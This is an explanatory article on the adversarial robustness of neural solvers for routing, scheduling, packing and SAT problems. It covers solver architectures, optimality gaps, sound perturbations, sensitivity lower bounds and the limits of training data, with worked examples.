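# Adversarial robustness of neural solvers for NP-hard problems: routing, scheduling and packing

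## What neural solvers do, and what counts as an attack on one

A neural solver is a trained network that outputs a solution to a combinatorial optimisation problem, or guides a search for one. Solving such a problem means finding the best arrangement in a finite but enormous set, such as the shortest delivery route or the schedule that finishes earliest. Operations researchers have designed algorithms for these problems by hand for decades, and the resulting programs, called classical solvers, are very good. A neural solver replaces some or all of the handmade rules with rules that a network learns from examples. Vinyals and colleagues published the first modern one for routing, the Pointer Network, in 2015. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 344 methods for routing alone. Researchers hope that neural solvers will save design work and solve many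 problems at once on graphics processors.

An *instance* is one concrete problem to solve, such as the coordinates of 100 cities. Researchers who study adversarial robustness look for instances, usually altered versions of ordinary ones, on which a solver does badly. Three weaknesses recur in their work: a small change to an instance can make the solution much worse, solvers do worse on instances unlike their training data (*distribution shift*), and it is hard to certify how far a solution is from the best possible one.

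### The problems

Nearly all the problems in this field are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

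NP-hardness describes the worst case, and people often read too much into it. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a computation over 3.36 billion walking times that produced a tour of 178 days and a proof that no tour is shorter. The proof took longer than finding the tour. According to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program LKH found a tour within 0.1% of the optimum in about an hour, and Helsgaun obtained the optimal tour the next day by merging 47 LKH tours. Further runs reached the same length, and the proof of optimality was completed about two months after those runs.

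The bars are an instance of the travelling salesman problem (TSP), in which the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city exactly once and returns to the start. With 100 cities there are about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ possible tours. Most neural work uses the Euclidean version, in which cities are points on a plane. In the asymmetric TSP, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A, as with one-way streets, so an instance is a table of distances rather than a map.

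The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a load limit for each vehicle. A solution is a set of routes that start and end at the depot, serve every customer once and keep each vehicle's load within the limit. The standard random instances with 100 customers have whole-number demands from 1 to 9 and vehicles that hold 50, so a typical solution needs at least ten routes.

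*Graph Neural Networks for Job Shop Scheduling Problems* (Smit, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a job-shop problem in which each job is a chain of operations that must run in a fixed order, each on a given machine for a given time. A machine handles one operation at a time and may not interrupt it. The usual aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes. For example, job A might need machine 1 for three hours and then machine 2 for two, while job B needs machine 1 for one hour and then machine 2 for four. If A goes first on both machines, the makespan is nine hours; if B goes first, it is seven. A solver must choose an order for every pair of operations that need the same machine, and these choices interact.

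Bin packing means fitting items into as few containers as possible, or filling one container as fully as possible. Researchers often report *utilisation*, the share of the container's volume that the items fill. The online version is harder because items arrive one by one and the solver must place each before the later ones are known.

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) serves mainly as a test bed. An instance is a logical formula, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example (v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃), which is satisfiable because setting v₁ to true makes both brackets true. SAT is convenient because many other problems translate into it, and because an experimenter can rewrite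 a formula in ways that provably don't change whether it is satisfiable.

### From an instance to a solution

A *constructive solver* builds its solution one step at a time. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) introduced the Attention Model, from which many later constructive solvers descend. The model's procedure for the TSP illustrates this step-by-step construction.

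An encoder first turns the two coordinates of each city into a list of 128 numbers, the city's embedding. Three attention layers then mix the embeddings, so that each comes to describe the city's place among all the others. This happens once per instance. After that a decoder builds the tour. At every step it forms a query vector *q* from the average of all the embeddings, the embedding of the city where the tour began and the embedding of the city where the tour now stands. It compares *q* with a key vector *kⱼ* for each city *j* and computes a score:

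$$u_j = 10\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors. Cities already on the tour get a score of minus infinity instead. This step is called *masking*. A softmax function, $p_j = e^{u_j} / \sum_i e^{u_i}$, converts the scores into probabilities, and a masked city therefore has probability zero. If two cities remain with scores 2 and 0.5, their probabilities are 82% and 18%. The solver moves to one of them, updates the query and repeats until no city is left. It can take the likeliest city every time (greedy decoding), or it can sample many tours and keep the shortest; Kool and colleagues sampled 1,280.

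For the CVRP, the mask also excludes any customer whose demand exceeds the vehicle's remaining capacity. In scheduling, a move is the next operation to start, and the mask excludes operations whose predecessors have not yet been scheduled. In packing, a move is a position for the current item, and the mask excludes positions where the item would overlap another or extend outside the container.

Masking affects robustness because it limits how a solver can fail. A masked routing solver always returns a legal tour, however strange the input, so an attack can only make the tour longer. Kool and colleagues point out that many practical constraints are too complicated for a simple mask, and in those cases a legal solution is no longer guaranteed. Masking also doesn't correct poor choices. The probability of a whole tour is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the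 steps before it. A greedy constructive solver never revises a step, so after a bad early move it can only choose among the remaining cities.

The training needs no solved examples. Kool and colleagues generated cities uniformly at random in a unit square, sampled a tour π for each instance *s* from the current network, and compared its length *L*(π) with a baseline *b*(*s*), the length of the greedy tour from the best network so far. The REINFORCE algorithm, a standard method of reinforcement learning, then follows the gradient

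$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[(L(\pi) - b(s))\,\nabla \log p(\pi \mid s)\right]$$

downhill. In words: if the sampled tour beat the baseline, make its moves more likely, and if it lost, make them less likely. For the TSP this ran for 100 rounds of 1.28 million fresh instances each. Smit and colleagues found the same preference for reinforcement learning in job-shop scheduling, for the same reason: supervised learning needs optimal solutions as labels, and those are expensive.

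All 128 million of those training instances came from one simple procedure. Kool and colleagues specialised deliberately, arguing that complexity theory deals with the worst case, while a user with one type of instance needs an algorithm for that type only. An adversarial test measures how much worse the solver does on instances of another type.

*Heat-map solvers* use a network to score every edge at once by how likely it is to belong to a good tour, and a separate procedure then builds a tour from the scores. A single pass through the network is fast, but the scores stay fixed as the tour grows, which Ba and colleagues give as one reason simple decoding of a heat map does poorly. The separate procedure can matter more than the network. In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the heat-map solver DIMES on 1,000 ordinary 100-city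 instances. Greedy selection of edges gave tours that were on average 14.65% longer than the optimum. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many modifications and concentrates on the promising ones, reduced this to 0.05%. Zhou and colleagues also cite a finding that such a search does well even when the heat map is almost all zeros. If a heat-map solver withstands an attack, the reason may therefore be the search rather than the network.

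Other networks *guide the search* of a classical algorithm. NeuroLKH replaces only the LKH heuristic's handmade rule for deciding which edges to try first. Neural versions of large neighbourhood search repeatedly remove part of a complete solution and rebuild it, using a network for one or both steps. Unlike a greedy constructive solver, these hybrids can correct the network's mistakes, but they take longer to run.

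### The optimality gap

The usual measure of quality is the optimality gap, the extra cost of a solution relative to the optimum:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{cost of the solution} - \text{optimal cost}}{\text{optimal cost}}$$

On random 100-city instances, the greedy tours from Kool and colleagues' solver averaged 8.12 in length, 4.53% above the optimal average of 7.76 (the percentage is calculated from unrounded lengths). Sampling 1,280 tours reduced the gap to 2.26%. Always going to the nearest unvisited city, a very crude rule, gave a gap of 24.73%.

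The optimum is often unknown, so researchers measure the gap against the best solution they have. For the CVRP with 100 customers, Kool and colleagues had to use the classical heuristic LKH3, because the exact solver Gurobi could not handle more than 20 customers. A gap measured against a heuristic may understate the true one. The reported gaps are also averages, here over 10,000 instances, and an average of 4.5% can include a few terrible tours, which are what an attack tries to find.

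### How an attack differs from one on an image classifier

The vocabulary of attacks comes from image recognition, where an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by at most a tiny amount ε. The change is too small for a person to notice, so the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat", and a classifier that now answers "dog" is wrong. Almost none of this reasoning applies to routing, scheduling or packing.

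Every altered instance is a legitimate problem. An attacker can move 100 cities anywhere and they will still have a shortest tour, whereas a heavily altered image ends up as grey noise with no correct label. Geisler and colleagues stress that adversarial instances are therefore neither anomalies nor statistical defects. A general-purpose solver ought to handle them.

However, the correct answer may change along with the instance. Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square and a fifth lies near the centre. The shortest tour visits the fifth city between the two upper corners if it is slightly above the centre, and between the two lower corners if it is slightly below. A tiny move can therefore change the optimal order, but it hardly changes the optimal length. Moving one city by a distance δ changes the length of any tour by at most 2δ, so the shortest length also changes by at most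 2δ. This is a good reason to judge a solver by the length of its tour rather than by whether the tour matches a particular optimal one.

If changing an instance may also change its correct answer, an attacker needs some other way to show that the solver is at fault. Geisler and colleagues use only *sound perturbations*, changes after which the correct answer is provably known without running a solver. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, require only that a change cannot make the optimum worse, such as making a road shorter or dropping a rule that one job must wait for another. Suppose the optimum was 100 and the solver returned 105. After a road is made shorter, the optimum is at most 100, so if the solver now returns 112, its gap to the optimum has grown from 5 to at least 12. The attacker can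 show this without computing the new optimum. Zhou and colleagues allow the cities to be moved arbitrarily and run a strong classical solver on the altered instances, which is the most flexible approach but also takes the most computation as instances grow.

The word "imperceptible" loses its meaning too, because nobody judges a list of coordinates or processing times by eye, and there is no threshold below which a change is sure to leave the solution the same. Attackers still work under a budget, such as a maximum number of altered edges or added cities, but Geisler and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both interpret it as the severity of a distribution shift, meaning how far the instance has moved from the training data. A failure after one small change suggests that the solver is unstable even near its training data, while a failure after the attacker has rearranged the whole instance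 may only confirm that the solver has never encountered such instances. Papers report both as a lack of robustness, so the rule that says which changes are allowed (the *perturbation model*) and the size of the budget matter as much as the main reported result.

Some defences from image recognition are unsuitable for the same reason. TRADES, a well-known method, trains a classifier to give similar outputs for a picture and its altered copy. Zhou and colleagues point out that this makes no sense in routing, where an instance and its altered copy generally have different optimal tours.

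A solver's solution can get worse by degrees, unlike a classifier's label, which is either right or wrong. Lu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the solver's solution gets worse at all while the optimum gets no worse. A solution that is 0.1% worse and one that is 50% worse both count, so a success rate means little without the size of the loss. They also compare every attack with random changes to the same number of edges. Because hard problems are somewhat erratic by nature, only damage beyond what random changes cause shows that the attacker has found something specific to the solver.

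Attacks also differ in the information they require. A *white-box* attack uses the network's gradients to work out which way to move each city. A *black-box* attack uses only the solver's outputs. It changes the instance, runs the solver, and keeps the change if the result got worse. Black-box attacks are slower, but they also work on classical solvers, which generally have no gradients to use, so they are the natural choice for running the same test on neural and classical solvers.

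### Who the adversary is

Neural solvers usually have no malicious attacker. Zhou and colleagues say that in practice there may be nobody trying to compromise a routing model, and they use "attacker" for any method of generating instances on which the current model underperforms. They recommend generating such instances as a sanity check before deployment. In their example, a delivery company adds some new customers whose addresses happen to form a pattern the solver handles badly. The solver then produces a very poor route, which costs the company money even though no one meant any harm.

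On this reading, an attack is a search for bad cases. It proves that bad instances exist within a certain distance of ordinary ones, but it does not measure how often a company's orders will produce one. A company with steady demand might go years without meeting the worst instance that a gradient-based search can find.

A real adversary could exist wherever outsiders supply part of the instance. A customer could split or relocate orders to get earlier service. A user of a shared computing cluster could misstate how long jobs will take or which jobs depend on each other, and a competitor could place orders to make a rival's routes longer. These outsiders would be weaker than the attackers in most experiments, who can alter any customer or edge and can often read the network's gradients. An outsider controls only their own orders or jobs and may see only the solver's results, such as when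 a delivery arrives. Testing that threat would require a black-box attack that changes only a few entries in the instance.

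## What theory says about whether a robust solver can exist

If running time does not matter, a perfectly robust solver exists, because a program that compares every possible tour finds the shortest one whatever an attacker does to the instance. Even 100 cities have far too many tours to compare, so the question is whether a fast, trained solver can also be robust. The answer depends on what the training data can cover, how much a fast network can compute, and what has to stay stable. When an instance changes a little, the value of the best solution also changes only a little, but the solution itself can change completely.

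### The optimal cost changes gradually

The limit of 2*d* for moving one city by *d* extends to an attacker who moves *k* cities by at most *d* each. Every city has two tour edges, and by the triangle inequality an edge's length changes by at most *d* for each endpoint that moves. No tour can therefore grow or shrink by more than 2*kd*. The old optimal tour, of length *L*, now has length at most *L* + 2*kd*, and the new optimum cannot be longer than that. Swapping the roles of the old instance *s* and the new instance *s′* gives the limit in the other direction, so

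$$|\mathrm{OPT}(s') - \mathrm{OPT}(s)| \le 2kd.$$

For 100 random cities in a unit square, the optimal tour length is about 7.8. Moving one city by 0.01 changes the optimum by at most 0.02, or about 0.26%. Moving all 100 cities by 0.01 could in principle change it by 2, or 26%, but random moves mostly cancel out and change it far less. An experimenter can use this bound to attribute a longer tour to the solver without solving the altered instance. If a solver's tour grows from 8.1 to 9.0 after one city moves by 0.01, the change in the optimum accounts for at most 0.02 of the increase.

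A similar bound holds in job-shop scheduling. Once the order of operations on every machine is fixed, the makespan is the total duration of the longest chain of operations in which each waits for the one before. An operation appears at most once in a chain, so changing one operation's duration by *d* changes the makespan of any fixed order by at most *d*. The best makespan over all orders therefore also changes by at most *d*.

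In bin packing, resizing one item changes the minimum number of bins by at most one, because the resized item can always move to a bin of its own. This is a coarser kind of stability, because the number of bins can only change in whole steps. Two items of size 0.5 fit in one bin of size 1, but if one grows to 0.501, they need two bins, so a 0.2% change in one item doubles the number of bins. In an instance that needs 100 bins, one extra bin is an increase of only 1%.

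Capacitated vehicle routing has both kinds of behaviour. Moving customers obeys the 2*kd* bound because the old routes stay legal. Raising a customer's demand by one unit, however, may overload a vehicle, which makes the old routes illegal and can require an extra trip. If a spare vehicle can carry the order, serving that customer separately adds at most twice the customer's distance from the depot.

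These bounds allow for a solver whose objective value is stable. If its gap never exceeds 5%, its tour in the 100-city example is at most 8.19 long before the city moves and at most 8.21 afterwards. But some classical fast algorithms are not this stable. In *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966), Graham analysed cases in which adding processors makes a set of tasks finish later.

This happens, for example, with nine tasks that last 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours. Task 9 must wait for task 1, and tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4. Whenever a machine is free, it starts the first task on the list that is ready. With three machines, task 4 starts at hour 2, task 9 starts at hour 3, and all the tasks are finished by hour 12. With four machines, task 4 starts at once and ends at hour 2. Tasks 5 to 8 then occupy all the machines, so task 9 has to wait until hour 6 and the schedule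 ends at hour 15. The optimum is no worse with four machines, since a scheduler could leave the fourth idle and still finish at hour 12.

Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* adds that some algorithms also produce schedules that finish later when tasks become shorter or when some tasks no longer have to wait for others. *On the monotonicity of certain bin packing algorithms* gives examples of the same weakness in Best-Fit, a packing heuristic that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. Best-Fit can use more bins after items shrink or are removed. Next-Fit, a cruder rule that keeps only one bin open at a time, never does this. A neural solver that does worse on an easier version of an instance therefore shares a fault with some respected classical heuristics.

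### The optimal solution can change completely

In the asymmetric TSP, a small change in the cost of one road can replace every road in the best tour. Suppose 100 cities lie on a ring. Every clockwise road between neighbours costs 1, as does every anticlockwise one except for a single road that costs 1.01. All other roads cost 10. The best tour goes clockwise and costs 100. If roadworks raise the cost of one clockwise road to 1.02, the clockwise tour costs 100.02 and the anticlockwise tour, at 100.01, becomes the best. The optimal cost rises by only 0.01%.

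A solver judged by cost has no difficulty here, because either direction is almost perfect on both instances. A supervised solver that learns to copy optimal tours has a harder task, because all 100 roads in the optimal tour are replaced at once by 100 others. If the network's output varies smoothly, it will give both directions a score of about one half near the point where the optimal direction switches. A constructive solver can still handle this, because it can take a first step clockwise and then keep going clockwise. A heat-map solver, however, fixes all its scores in advance. If a greedy procedure then picks some clockwise and some anticlockwise roads, the tour must include at least one road that costs 10, which brings its total cost to at least 109.

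Kumabe and Yoshida (2022), in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, proved that deterministic algorithms cannot avoid jumps of this kind even when finding a short path between two points, a problem that is easy to solve exactly. An algorithm is *Lipschitz continuous* if changing the input by δ changes its output by at most a fixed constant times δ. They measure the change in the output mainly by the total length of the roads that differ. They showed that no deterministic algorithm is Lipschitz continuous if its path is always within some fixed multiple of the shortest length.

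To see why, suppose two separate paths connect the points, and the first gradually lengthens until the second is far shorter. The algorithm must switch paths at some point, where an arbitrarily small change in the input replaces the whole path. The proof doesn't depend on running time, and the same reasoning applies to the ring of cities. Greedy decoding of a neural network is deterministic, so it is also subject to such jumps.

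Only discrete outputs have this problem. *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games* (2024) notes that deterministic algorithms can be Lipschitz continuous when their outputs are continuous quantities. A heat map is continuous, but the tour that a procedure builds from it is discrete, so proving that a network's scores are smooth doesn't prove that its tours are stable.

A randomized algorithm can get around the theorem. Suppose both paths have length close to *L*, and the algorithm tolerates solutions up to a fraction ε too long. It draws a random threshold between −ε*L* and +ε*L* and takes the first path unless that path is longer than the second by more than the threshold. If a road grows by δ, the choice changes with probability about δ/(2ε*L*). Switching paths drops and adds roads with a total length of about 2*L*, so the expected change in the output is about δ/ε. If ε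 is 1%, the output changes on average by about 100 times as much as the input, and halving ε doubles that ratio.

For general graphs with *n* vertices, Kumabe and Yoshida built an algorithm whose constant grows no faster than (log *n*)³/ε, and proved that no algorithm can do better than the order of 1/ε. A neural solver that samples its tours is also a randomised algorithm, but keeping the shortest of 1,280 samples, as Kool and colleagues did, largely undoes the smoothing. On the ring, the samples would almost certainly include both directions, and the solver would switch abruptly to whichever was shorter, though this would not make its tours any longer.

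### Average sensitivity

Researchers have a measure for how much of a solution changes when part of the instance disappears. Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, define the *average sensitivity* of an algorithm *A* on a graph *G* with *m* edges as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} d\big(A(G),\,A(G-e)\big),$$

where *G* − *e* is the graph without edge *e*, and *d* counts the elements that belong to one solution but not the other. For a randomised algorithm, *d* compares the two distributions of outputs instead.

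Their result for minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect all the vertices, shows that two solvers can find equally good solutions but differ greatly in stability. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the edges in order of increasing weight and keeps each one that does not close a loop. If a tree edge is deleted, the algorithm replaces only that edge, and deleting any other edge leaves the tree unchanged. With 100 vertices and all 4,950 possible edges, the tree has 99 edges, so only 2% of deletions affect it and the average sensitivity is about 0.04. Prim's algorithm, which grows the tree outwards from one vertex, also always finds an optimal tree, but with a natural rule for breaking ties its average sensitivity can grow in proportion to the number of edges.

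For some problems, no algorithm is stable. One example is finding a shortest path between two opposite vertices on a ring of *n* vertices. Half of all edge deletions break the chosen path and force the algorithm to take the other side of the ring. Varma and Yoshida show that choosing the side at random doesn't help. In the earlier example with two paths, the algorithm still had a choice because a road became slightly longer rather than disappearing.

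Average sensitivity measures the effect of random deletions, which are much like the random changes that Lu and colleagues use as a baseline. An attacker looks for the worst deletion instead, and the worst-case measure is called *sensitivity*. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (Yoshida and Zhang, 2026) shows that for some problems, an algorithm cannot become stable by accepting a slightly worse solution. One such problem is to satisfy as many clauses as possible in a formula where every clause has three variables. Any algorithm that always gets close enough to the maximum must, on some formula, change a fixed fraction of its output when one clause is deleted.

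The proof uses error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings in which any two strings differ in many places. It constructs formulas that each have only one codeword satisfying them completely, and any assignment that nearly satisfies a formula must be close to that formula's codeword. Two neighbouring formulas differ in only a few clauses, but their codewords are far apart. The output of a near-optimal algorithm must therefore change greatly between some pair of neighbours. This holds for randomised algorithms and regardless of computing power, so a larger network would not help.

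*Sensitivity and Locality Lower Bounds via Low-Soundness Label Cover* (Fleming, Hopkins and Yoshida, 2026) extended such results to much looser approximations. In Set Cover, the task is to cover *n* elements with as few of the available sets as possible. Even an algorithm allowed to use a small power of log *n* times the minimum number of sets must have a sensitivity that grows as a power of *n*.

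Robustness is easier to achieve for packing and some scheduling problems. For the simple knapsack problem, in which an item's value is proportional to its weight, *Average sensitivity of the Knapsack Problem* (2024) gives an algorithm that fills all but a fraction ε of the knapsack (or packs everything, if everything fits) and has an average sensitivity of 1/ε + 2. With ε = 10%, deleting an item causes about 12 others to be added to or removed from the knapsack on average, however many items there are.

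Work on online packing measures stability by the *migration factor*, the total size of the items the algorithm moves divided by the size of the item that has just arrived. *A Robust AFPTAS for Online Bin Packing with Polynomial Migration* (2013) describes Epstein and Levin's result that, for large instances, an algorithm can stay within a fraction ε of the optimum with a migration factor that depends only on ε, but no algorithm can stay exactly optimal with a constant migration factor. *Robust Online Algorithms for Dynamic Problems* (2019) reports the same contrast in scheduling. Near-optimal schedules on identical machines need only limited rearrangement, while exact schedules on machines of different speeds can need rearrangement that grows with the number of machines.

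None of these impossibility results rules out a solver whose solution *cost* is robust, because a solver may rearrange the whole tour after a small change to the input and still return an excellent one. Stability of the solution itself matters to a company that wants its drivers to keep familiar routes, and to anyone who trains a network to imitate optimal solutions.

### What labelled training data can cover

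A supervised solver also needs enough suitable examples. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) argues that nobody can generate them efficiently for NP-hard problems. Its theorems concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given set of cities has a tour shorter than 7.5. The tour itself is a short proof of a "yes", but there seems to be no short proof of a "no" in general. The argument assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that NP differs from coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs.

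Suppose a generator flips coins and then, in polynomial time, outputs an instance with its correct label. The flips are a short proof of the label, whether "yes" or "no", because anyone can rerun the generator with them and confirm that it outputs the same instance and label. If the generator could produce every instance of an NP-hard problem, every "no" instance would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. Assuming they are not equal, the generator must miss some instances. The instances it does produce form an easier problem that is in both NP and coNP and is not NP-hard.

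A generator for the TSP could, for example, produce instances with known optimal tours by placing all the cities on a circle, since the optimal tour then just goes round it. A network trained on such data could learn to sort cities by their angle from the centre, score perfectly on every test from the same generator and fail on ordinary maps. The angle is a *spurious cue*, a feature that gives the right answer only because of how the data were made. As an extreme case, Yehuda and colleagues constructed an artificial NP-hard problem for which *every* efficient generator produces long instances whose first bit almost always reveals the answer.

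They also trained networks to decide whether the results of one database query always contain the results of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact theorem prover, then generated 99 more from each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the label. Five networks, each trained on 15 million examples, averaged 94.2% accuracy on new data made in the same way. Accuracy fell on the complete set of 537 million small query pairs, where answering "no" every time would score over 90%, and fell further on a balanced set of large queries. Query size may explain part of the second drop, but the experiment shows that a test set from the training generator can overstate a network's accuracy.

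The theorem proves that an efficient generator misses some instances, but it does not establish how many, or whether anyone would meet them in practice. It applies only to generators that produce exact labels in polynomial time. Many supervised routing solvers learn from random cities labelled by Concorde, an exact solver with no polynomial limit on its running time, so the theorem does not cover them. Geisler and colleagues argue, plausibly but by analogy rather than proof, that the concern extends to such data because a sparse enough sample could equally have come from an efficient generator.

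Geisler and colleagues hope that attacks can reach instances the generator missed, and their sound perturbations can reach some of them. But an efficient generator followed by an efficient attack that preserves or updates the label is itself an efficient generator of labelled instances, so by the coin-flip argument it must also miss some.

The theorem does not apply to solvers trained by reinforcement learning, such as the Attention Model, because they need no labels, as Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge. The Attention Model's training generator can also produce any arrangement of cities in the square, up to rounding, but this guarantees very little in practice. The probability that 100 uniformly random cities all fall in the left half of the square is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a training run of 128 million instances will almost certainly never include one.

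A network can therefore still learn strategies that work only when cities are evenly spread. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, suggest that such overfitting may be one reason reinforcement-learning solvers do worse on unfamiliar distributions.

### Accuracy and robustness need not conflict in principle

In image recognition, training a classifier to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. One reason is that an altered picture may belong to a different class while training still uses the old label. Geisler and colleagues argue that sound perturbations remove this conflict because the altered instance always has a correct label.

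The proof compares the standard and adversarial risks of a solver *f*. The standard risk *R*(*f*) is its average error on clean instances. The adversarial risk *R*ₐ(*f*) is its average error when an attacker replaces each instance with the worst one that the perturbation model allows. The attacker may also leave an instance unchanged, so *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*ₐ(*f*). A solver that always answers correctly has zero risk on both measures. If such a solver is available, any solver that minimises the adversarial risk has zero adversarial risk, and therefore zero standard risk.

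The argument assumes that a perfect solver is available. Geisler and colleagues state this as a best possible risk of zero, and their main text requires sufficient compute and a model that is "expressive enough". A network of unlimited size meets the condition, since it could store the answer to every instance. Real networks are far more limited. For *n* cities, the Attention Model makes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to *n*², or about 10,000 per attention layer for 100 cities. If a network of this kind answered every instance of an NP-hard problem correctly at every size, P would equal NP. Complexity theorists consider success almost as unlikely even with a separate network of moderate size trained for each number of cities.

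The proof does not apply when no available solver is perfect. Suppose a fast architecture can represent only two solvers. One makes errors on 1% of clean instances and 30% of attacked ones, and the other on 3% and 10%. Even with exact labels and a sound attack, choosing between them means giving up either accuracy or robustness. Geisler and colleagues have shown that the labels don't force a trade-off, but limited capacity still can. They suggest that a lack of expressiveness explains why strong attacks still fool their adversarially trained network. Their evidence does not rule out a simpler explanation, that a better network of the same size exists but training did not find it. Experiments are needed to show whether defended solvers lose accuracy in practice.

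The proof also counts answers only as right or wrong, which is a stricter standard than most users need. A delivery company would be content with a tour that is always within 2% of the shortest. For cities on a plane, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee this despite NP-hardness. NP-hardness is more restrictive for packing problems that need only a few bins. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether a set of items needs two bins or three, and using three when two are enough is 50% more than necessary.

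### Proofs about trained networks

Few theorems deal with neural solvers directly, and recent ones cover parts of the problem. Le and Weber (2026), in *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, study networks that train on small graphs and then predict optimal values on larger ones. Their problems include MAX-CUT, the task of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. For graphs in which the number of edges at each vertex stays below a fixed limit, they prove that if two graphs agree closely on a finite set of numerical features, their optimal values, adjusted for size, are also close. This guarantee extends to a network's predictions only if the network computes the features accurately, its final step is stable, and its training data cover the relevant range. The theorem concerns the optimal value, which is also the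 stable quantity in routing and scheduling. It does not provide a solution that achieves that value.

*Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (2026) proves a continuity result for one step inside a solver. The step approximates a vector **x** by a weighted mixture of generated vertices, which are corner points of the region of allowed solutions. A penalty of strength γ keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. If *V* is the matrix of vertices, the weights change by at most ‖*V*‖/γ times the size of the change in **x**. A stronger penalty makes the step more stable but the approximation less exact. The bound applies while the vertices stay the same, and it covers only the weights, so the final discrete solution can still change abruptly.

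Even basic learning guarantees are missing for complete routing solvers. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) presents a solver that constructs a solution and then refines it, but leaves the theory to future work. One open question is how many training instances the solver would need before its solutions were, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the optimum and rarely broke a constraint. An answer would cover instances like those in training, but a guarantee against an attacker would also have to cover instances the attacker has altered.

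## Attacks where the correct answer is known in advance

Sound perturbations are hard to find because there is no known general shortcut from the answer for one instance to the answer for an altered copy. *Reoptimisation* is the task of updating an optimal solution after a small change to the instance. *Reoptimization of Parameterized Problems* (2018) gives the usual argument that this stays hard, which is that an efficient way to make each small update would solve the original problem. For example, one could solve any formula by starting with an empty one, adding one clause at a time, and updating the satisfying assignment after each. In *Finding Optimal Solutions With Neighborly Help*, Burjons, Frei and colleagues (2019) proved the stronger result that finding an assignment that satisfies the whole formula is NP-hard even if, for every clause, someone supplies an assignment that satisfies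 all the other clauses.

Sound perturbations are special cases in which a short argument is enough to establish the correct answer to the changed problem. In a paper presented at ICLR 2022, Geisler and colleagues found such perturbations for satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem and used them to attack three neural solvers.

### The attack objective

Let *x* be a clean instance with a known solution *Y*, let *f* be the solver, and let ℓ be a loss that grows as the solver's output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker looks for the altered instance *x̃* that solves

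$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),\tilde{Y}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde{x}\in G(x,Y)\ \text{ and }\ \tilde{Y}=h(\tilde{x},x,Y).$$

The perturbation model *G* changes the problem instance, and the function *h* converts the original instance's answer into an answer for the changed one. If the perturbation is sound, *h* provably gives a correct answer without a solver. The network's weights stay fixed. An instance may have several optimal solutions, but the attacker needs to know only one.

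### Three edits to a formula

A SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause contains literals, which are variables or negated variables. A satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause.

In a satisfiable formula, the attacker may add and delete literals anywhere, provided that every clause keeps at least one literal that the known assignment makes true. Take the formula

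(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Two assignments satisfy it. One makes a and c true and b false, and the other does the reverse. Suppose the attacker knows only the first of these. Deleting b from the first clause leaves

a and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

The known assignment still works, so the correct answer is still "satisfiable". The other assignment no longer works, so the solver now has one solution to find instead of two. The attacker may not delete *a* from the first clause instead, because the remaining literal, *b*, is false under the known assignment. The other assignment would satisfy the resulting formula, but the attacker could not know this without more searching. The rule therefore excludes some changes that would keep the formula satisfiable, but it guarantees that every change it allows does so.

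Unsatisfiable formulas allow two other edits. In the formula

a and (not a or b) and (not b),

the first clause forces a to be true, the second then forces b to be true, and the third forbids it. The attacker may delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because each deletion removes one way of satisfying a clause and never adds one. Deleting "not a" from the second clause gives a and b and (not b), which is still a contradiction, and a more obvious one. The attacker may also add clauses, such as (a or c). The original three clauses cannot all be true together, and no extra clause can change that.

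### How gradients choose the edits

The target was NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a node for each literal and each clause, and an edge between each clause and the literals it contains. Each node carries 128 numbers, which it updates by exchanging messages with its neighbours for 26 rounds. Each literal node then outputs a number, called its vote, and the average vote determines whether the answer is "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The only feedback in training is whether this answer was right.

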